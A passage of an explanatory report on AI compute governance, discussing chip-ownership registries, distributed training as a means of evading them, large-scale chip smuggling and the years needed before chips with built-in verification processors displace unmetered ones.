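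*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) is more optimistic about registries that track who owns each chip. Spreading training across many sites is inefficient, so an evader needs more chips in total, and unregistered ones are hard to find if the registry covers most of the supply. Getting enough of them would take large-scale smuggling or a secret chip factory. The paper acknowledges that mixing old, unregistered chips with new ones makes a registry less effective.

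Large-scale chip smuggling already happens. Transformer quotes a researcher who says single shipments can include 10,000 chips. At the assumed speed, that many chips could perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, three times the EU threshold. In 2025 Huang said there was no evidence that anyone had diverted AI chips, but by December 2026 he conceded that computers containing Nvidia chips had reached China illegally, and blamed a supply chain too complicated to track.

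Meters in new chips would also leave today's chips unmetered for years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantee processors would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work to displace other chips in frontier development. Adding the processor to existing chips would be quicker, but an added processor might be easier to separate from the chip, and somebody could divert chips before technicians fitted it. In the meantime, inspectors could count the chips in known data centres and install cameras to check that the chips stay there, which Scher and Thiergart say would require access but no new technology.
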